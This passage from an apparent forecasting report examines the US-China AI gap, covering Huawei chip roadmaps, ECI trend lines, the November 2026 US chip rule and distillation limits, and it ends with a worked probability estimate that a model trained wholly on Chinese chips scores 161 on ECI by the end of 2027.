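Policymakers use such estimates. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report that the White House had considered Huawei's production capacity before allowing Nvidia to sell H200s to China. US officials first confirmed in July 2026 that shipments had begun, according to Legis1.

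### Release dates and specifications

Huawei has mostly kept to the dates it announced in September 2025. Gordon (2025) reported in *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters* that the 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT at the end of that year. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI. In December, MiniMax named the 950DT among the chips it uses, so it also seems to have arrived on time.

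Huawei's specifications are less reliable than its dates. The company said all its new chips would have HBM of its own design, but the 950PR apparently does not, and the card on sale is about a fifth slower than announced. The first 950DTs probably also have a third less memory than Huawei promised. A forecaster who takes Huawei's roadmap at face value will probably get the date right but overestimate performance somewhat.

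Forecasts based on rumours and trends did worse. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman listed an Ascend 920 due later that year, but Huawei's September roadmap left it out and listed the 950 series instead. They also wrote that Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth "as soon as the next generation" if recent trends continued. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 TB per second, half that of Nvidia's B300, and Nvidia's newer Rubin reaches 22 TB per second. They did mention export controls on HBM as an obstacle, and their main forecast, that China would not overtake the West in computing power within a few years, still looks right.

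### Would domestic chips only run finished models?

In 2025, analysts expected developers to use Huawei's chips primarily to run finished models (inference) and to train the largest models on other hardware, according to RCR Wireless. Huawei itself had stressed inference, according to Blablová and Rahman, and ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training.

The strictest version of this forecast, that Chinese chips would be useful only for inference, was already false because Huawei had trained its PanGu-α language model on Ascend chips in 2021. Toner, Xiao and Ding noted, however, that the model was apparently trained with much less computing power than good practice required. In January 2024, the Chinese company iFlytek reportedly trained its Spark 3.5 model entirely on domestic hardware.

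Any forecast that ruled out the training of a very large model on Chinese chips by the end of 2026 was wrong, because Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on them. ByteDance has also reportedly pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, despite its earlier plans.

The analysts' version is much safer because it includes the word "primarily". Half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 950PRs, which it designed mainly to process prompts, and DeepSeek's most visible work on Ascend chips is still inference. Blablová and Rahman were also careful: they considered the domestic supply insufficient for training "on the frontier of scaling", but did not think large training runs were impossible. LongCat-2.0 doesn't contradict them, because its training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4.

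### Claims too vague to score

Company leaders' public statements are often too vague to score. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "right behind us" and "very, very close". He didn't say whether he meant chips or models, or how many months behind counted as close. Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips in China at the time, so Huang had a reason to emphasise Chinese progress.

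Tao, the Huawei executive, said in the same August 2025 speech that Chinese companies should already be able to "largely overcome" the US limits on computing power. No measurement could show whether this was true. Tao also said Chinese models were on par with American ones. The best Chinese model was then about five points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, though someone could reasonably call that "on par" for everyday work.

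Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) took the opposite view, that the gap "may in fact be widening" because US companies had not released many of their models (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). The argument is sensible, but outsiders cannot check it, because "may" is compatible with any outcome and they cannot test unreleased models.

Other claims are conditional and cannot be checked. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American companies so much that China or somebody else would make faster progress. The US did not pass a law strict enough to test this. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, claimed in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". He was describing China at the time, not making a forecast, and by January 2023 China had binding rules for generative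 AI.

Stanford University's AI Index found in 2025 that the US lead in model quality had disappeared, according to Scientific American. A year later, Stanford wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Taken literally, the two statements mean that the lead disappeared and then partly returned, but the reports may just have used different tests or wording.

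### Which way the errors lean

Earlier forecasts sometimes underestimated China and sometimes overestimated it. Most forecasts of Huawei's output in 2025 were too low, while forecasts of its chips' performance tended to be too high. For models, the 2023 estimate overstated China's lag and the 2025 scenario slightly understated it. People may have overcorrected after DeepSeek's success with R1, but there are too few forecasts to establish that.

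Forecasts of the lag between models have been more accurate than forecasts of chip output, at least since 2025. One reason is that anyone can test a public model, so forecasters roughly agree on the current lag. Huawei keeps its production secret, and analysts disagree even about past years. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cited a report of 200,000 910Bs, while Patel and colleagues estimated 507,000 Ascends, most of them 910Bs. An error of that size in a forecast's starting figure carries over into every later year.

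The lag between models is also easier to forecast. It has stayed between four and eight months for most of the recent record-setting Chinese releases, so almost any moderate guess would have come close. Predicting that Huawei's output would rise by more than half in 2025 and nearly double in 2026 was much harder.

These comparisons cover only forecasts that people still remember, often because they were striking or came from someone important. Kessler's figure became well known partly because it was so low. Many unremarkable forecasts that the lag would stay at about half a year have probably been forgotten, although they would have scored well. It would therefore be a mistake to calculate a success rate from this record, or to trust a forecaster because of one famous correct forecast.

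Fixing the questions in advance and keeping every answer avoids this problem. The research group AI Digest did this in a 2025 survey of AI progress, whose results Epoch AI helped to analyse. On average, respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of two.

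## Forecasts for 2027 to 2030 and how to build one

Most published forecasts about Chinese AI concern the best Chinese model trained on any hardware. To forecast how a model trained only on Chinese chips will do, one has to start from these forecasts and estimate how much the chips add to the lag behind leading US models.

### Trend lines

scaling01 extended straight lines through past scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate when Chinese models will reach 161. That is the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026.

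| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% range | Months after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese developers | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11.0 |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 |

The central dates can't all be right, because they have China reaching a score after Moonshot, which is a Chinese developer. Each developer's trend line rests on only a few models, and anyone who picks the fastest developers will include some that have just been lucky. The national trend line is steadier but slower to reflect a real improvement.

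But March 2027 is probably too late. The lines used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which later rose to 157.3. The Chinese record has been rising by 12 to 16 points a year, so the remaining 3.7 points to 161 would take three to four months from K3's release in July. One of the newer Chinese flagships may already have reached that score.

If these lines continue, China never catches up, because the US line is steeper. But when scaling01 fitted curves to the Artificial Analysis index, they projected that Chinese models would pass US models in late 2027, and that Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February.

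### Why the two indices give opposite answers

Unlike ECI, the Artificial Analysis index has a maximum, and scores rise more slowly as they approach it. An invented example shows the effect. The leader starts at 88.1% on some test, the follower is six months behind, and the leader's odds of success grow by a factor of 2.7 each year:

| | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
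| Now | 88.1% | 81.8% | 6.3 | 6 months |
| Two years later, same rate of progress | 98.2% | 97.1% | 1.1 | 6 months |
| 20 months later, follower improving 30% faster | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0 | None |

The maximum alone shrinks the gap in points, but the curves cross only if the follower's is steeper. The crossover date depends heavily on how much steeper it is. If the follower in the example improved 20% faster instead of 30%, it would need 30 months to catch up. scaling01's article gives two dates for the crossover, late 2027 in the main text and early 2027 in a closing note.

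scaling01 checked whether the maximum explained the faster Chinese progress by converting the scores to a scale without one. Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of improvement than the US developers. The index's emphasis on agentic tasks and short coding problems is a better explanation, because these are easy to practise with reinforcement learning. Distillation may also have helped.

Nobody can now score the crossover forecast properly, because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in October.

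Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap is even less suitable for extrapolation. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) reports that the 3% figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. A straight line through May's 9% and the latest 3% reaches zero in November 2026, when the US lead on the Artificial Analysis index was growing.

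### What people in the industry expect

Expert opinion tends to shift with the latest model release. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that estimates of the US lead had fallen from three years or more to months, and then seemingly to weeks when K3 came out. Four months later, journalists were reporting a widening gap.

The nine-month figure in those reports is a worst case from DeepSeek. Its researchers estimated internally in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already put the lag at six to 18 months and mainly blamed a lack of computing power, according to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails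 US AI* (Li, 2026). Nine months is within Liang's range, so by his estimate the gap might not widen at all.

Release schedules are easier to check. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not arrive until about mid-2027. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and the new chip rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

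A slower release schedule lengthens a developer's average lag even if each model is as good on release day as it would have been on a faster schedule. The lag averages three months more than on release day if the developer releases every six months, and six months more if it releases every 12. Moving from six to 12 months therefore adds three months to the developer's average lag. The national lag would grow by less, because other Chinese developers release models in between.

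Researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance that a Chinese company overtakes the US leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek. In Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*, Tencent's Yao Shunyu sounds more optimistic, saying that a Chinese company could become the world leader in the same period. The two statements don't conflict, since something with a 20% chance could still happen. According to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), China is unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the US by 2030. The word "sustainably" makes this forecast hard to score, because China could lead for months without proving it wrong.

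### The November 2026 chip rule

The biggest recent change is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. Anyone who supplies advanced US chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

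The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The same limit allows only about 220 of Nvidia's B300s, which are much faster in 4-bit arithmetic. Cunningham estimates K3's pre-training at 250,000 chip-days, which would take 220 chips about three years. The limit also applies to the total across linked data centres. A developer could still rent small clusters in data centres that aren't linked, but these would suit experiments and inference rather than a large pre-training run.

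The rule's effect depends on how many licences the US grants and how well it enforces the licence requirement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details could still change.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International. Faisal reports that Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. A person familiar with its operations said the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall.

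The rule could therefore put the best Chinese model further behind leading US models while improving the best model trained on Chinese chips. If Moonshot has to train on Chinese chips, a more experienced team than Meituan's will be using them.

Imports of Nvidia chips would have the opposite effect. The US has approved sales of the H200, and Beijing has given DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional permission to buy some, according to Egypt Independent. A developer with enough H200s has less reason to risk training its flagship model on Ascend chips.

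### The action against distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic have also made it harder for other developers to train on their models' answers. One of The Business Times' sources said these safeguards contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. Faisal reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, so Chinese developers can still distill some US models.

The DeepSeek researchers' estimate implies that a complete cut-off would add three to six months. The formula in the section on the chip gap gives a similar figure, three to five months, for a threefold saving in compute. DeepSeek's researchers may know better than outsiders how much they rely on distillation. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that Moonshot's K3 was too good for its performance to be "explained away by distillation", according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models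 could be next* (2026). If Ball is right, Moonshot would lose less from a cut-off than DeepSeek expects to.

### Other reasons a trend could break

Chinese memory production could rise faster than expected. The estimate for 2026 varied by a factor of four depending on when CXMT was assumed to expand, and the same uncertainty applies to 2027. More chips would let more developers attempt large training runs, which probably matters more for the forecast than giving one developer a bigger cluster.

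US companies can also change the measured gap by holding models back. In July, scaling01 suspected that legal uncertainty about models with dangerous skills was delaying GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and predicted that nobody would talk about China catching up once they were out. Both have since been released, and the US lead appears to have grown. If US companies delay their next models for longer, the gap between released models will shrink even if what each country can build stays the same.

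AI could speed up AI research. US developers would probably gain more, because they have the best models to use as researchers and the most chips for running experiments. The speed-up could dominate a forecast for 2030 but would hardly affect one for 2027, because a backward-looking lag is slow to reflect a change in the leader's pace.

### The case for faster Chinese progress

Some analysts expect scarcity to help Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) reported that K3 unsettled investors by casting doubt on the idea that US companies could keep their lead by outspending Chinese rivals on computing power. In *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts heavy US use of Nvidia chips with a leaner Chinese approach and concludes that "time will tell" which works better.

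GLM-5.4 may be an example. Z.ai says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters, though so far this is only the company's claim. Most efficiency gains help US developers just as much, but memory savings may help Chinese developers more, because memory limited both Meituan's training run and Huawei's production.

Better software would also help. If Huawei's claim of 75% more useful work from the same chips is correct, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the improvement is worth:

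ln(1.75) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 0.22 years, or 2.6 months

At 130-fold growth, the software improvement would shorten the lag by 1.4 months. Even a large improvement in software would therefore remove only part of the extra lag from Chinese chips.

Yao cites China's electricity supply as another advantage, but extra power helps little without enough chips to use it. Somala and Bye think China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

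Money might become a problem before then. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, because the companies behind more than 1,100 language models are competing for low-margin business (凤凰网). Lea would like the industry to consolidate. Mergers might also shorten the lag, because each remaining developer would have more chips.

### A worked forecast for Chinese chips

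The example question is whether a model trained wholly on Chinese chips will score at least 161 on ECI by the end of 2027. ECI suits this question because it combines many tests and has no maximum score. A fixed score is also a simpler target than a lag behind US models, because later US progress doesn't change it.

The forecast starts from the date when the US trend line reached 161. The line passed K3's 157.3 around 10 February 2026 and, at 26 days per point, gained the remaining 3.7 points by mid-May 2026. The next step is to add three delays to that date.

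The baseline forecast puts the best Chinese models seven months behind the leading US models. The six record-setting Chinese models from July 2025 to July 2026 were six months behind on average, and the extra month is a judgment based on the new chip rule and signs that the gap has widened since September. A reasonable range is five to ten months. K3 was five months behind at release, and scaling01's national trend line implies a lag of about ten months for this score.

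The domestic-chip lag is six months. The estimates in the section on the chip gap were mostly between four and seven months. The lag could be as short as two months if the developer uses Chinese chips only for the final run, or as long as ten if LongCat-2.0 is weaker than it appears from Meituan's scores.

The last delay is the wait for a release, because a trend line can reach 161 between releases. If strong models trained on Chinese chips come out every six months, the wait ranges from zero to six months and averages three.

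7 + 6 + 3 = 16 months after mid-May 2026, or mid-September 2027

For the range, it would be too pessimistic to assume that everything goes wrong together. If each input has about an 80% chance of falling within its own range and the inputs are independent, one can square the distances from the centre, add them and take the square root. Revisions to ECI scores add another two months either way:

Earlier: √(2² + 4² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 5.7 months

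Later: √(3² + 4² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 6.2 months

The 80% range is therefore late March 2027 to late March 2028. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching 161 by the end of 2027 is about 77%.

That figure assumes a strong developer trains a flagship model on Chinese chips, says so, and has it tested. DeepSeek's reported plan for V5 makes this likely, but the company could go back to Nvidia chips as it did with R2. With a one-in-five chance that no such model appears, the final forecast is 0.77 × 0.8, or about 60%.

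The hardware should not prevent a model from reaching 161. Such a model would need about two to four times K3's training compute if methods did not improve. By Cunningham's central estimate, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install could do the final run in one to two months.

#### The resolution rule

The question resolves "yes" if a company has released a qualifying model by 31 December 2027 and Epoch AI lists it at 161 or higher on 31 March 2028. The three extra months leave time for testing. If Epoch AI replaces the index, the model's last published score on the old scale counts.

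A model qualifies if its developer states that it did all the pre-training and post-training on accelerators designed in China. Foreign-made parts in the chips don't disqualify it, nor do early experiments on Nvidia hardware or training data from US models. "Partly domestic" models such as MiniMax M4 don't qualify. The question resolves "no" if the developer doesn't disclose the type of hardware, if Epoch AI doesn't score the model, or if the developer admits that it used foreign chips in the final run.

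The probability would be much lower under a stricter rule that required Chinese-made memory or excluded distilled data, and outsiders could rarely check whether a model met that rule.

#### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

| Input | Central value | Range | Central date | Probability by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
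| Domestic-chip lag | 6 months | 2 to 10 | May 2027 to January 2028 | 80% to 35% |
| No qualifying model appears | 20% | 5% to 50% | – | 75% to 40% |
| Wait for a release | 3 months | 0 to 6 | June to December 2027 | 75% to 45% |
| Baseline lag | 7 months | 5 to 10 | July to December 2027 | 70% to 45% |
| Revisions to scores | None | 2 months either way | July to November 2027 | 70% to 50% |

The domestic-chip lag matters most to the forecast, although the baseline lag gets far more public attention. The domestic-chip lag is also the least well measured, because estimates of it rely largely on one model from an unusual developer. An independent ECI score for LongCat-2.0 would probably improve the forecast more than another estimate of how far K3 trails the US.

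The inputs are not independent. If the chip rule cuts Chinese developers off from Nvidia hardware, the baseline lag will grow, but the domestic-chip lag will shrink because more of the best developers will use Chinese chips. Adding the longest value of each lag would count the same shortage twice.

News about DeepSeek should change the forecast most. If the company confirms that it pre-trained V5 on Ascend chips, the allowance for no qualifying model could fall to 5%, raising the probability to about 73%. If it returns to Nvidia chips, the allowance might double to 40%, lowering the probability to about 46%.

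#### Extending the forecast to 2030

After 2027 it is more useful to forecast the lag itself, because any fixed score soon becomes too easy. Without the wait for a release, the central values above give a lag of 13 months for a model trained on Chinese chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power will grow about fourfold between 2026 and 2028. If an individual developer's disadvantage grows as much, the formula adds:

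ln(4) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 0.54 years, or 6.5 months

With effective compute growing 130-fold a year, it adds 3.4 months, which would make the lag in 2028 roughly 16 to 20 months on release day. Somala and Bye don't expect Huawei to gain on Nvidia before 2030, so there is no strong reason to expect the lag to shrink by then. But the range for 2030 should extend at least a year in each direction, because a change in the pace of US research would have had time to affect the lag.
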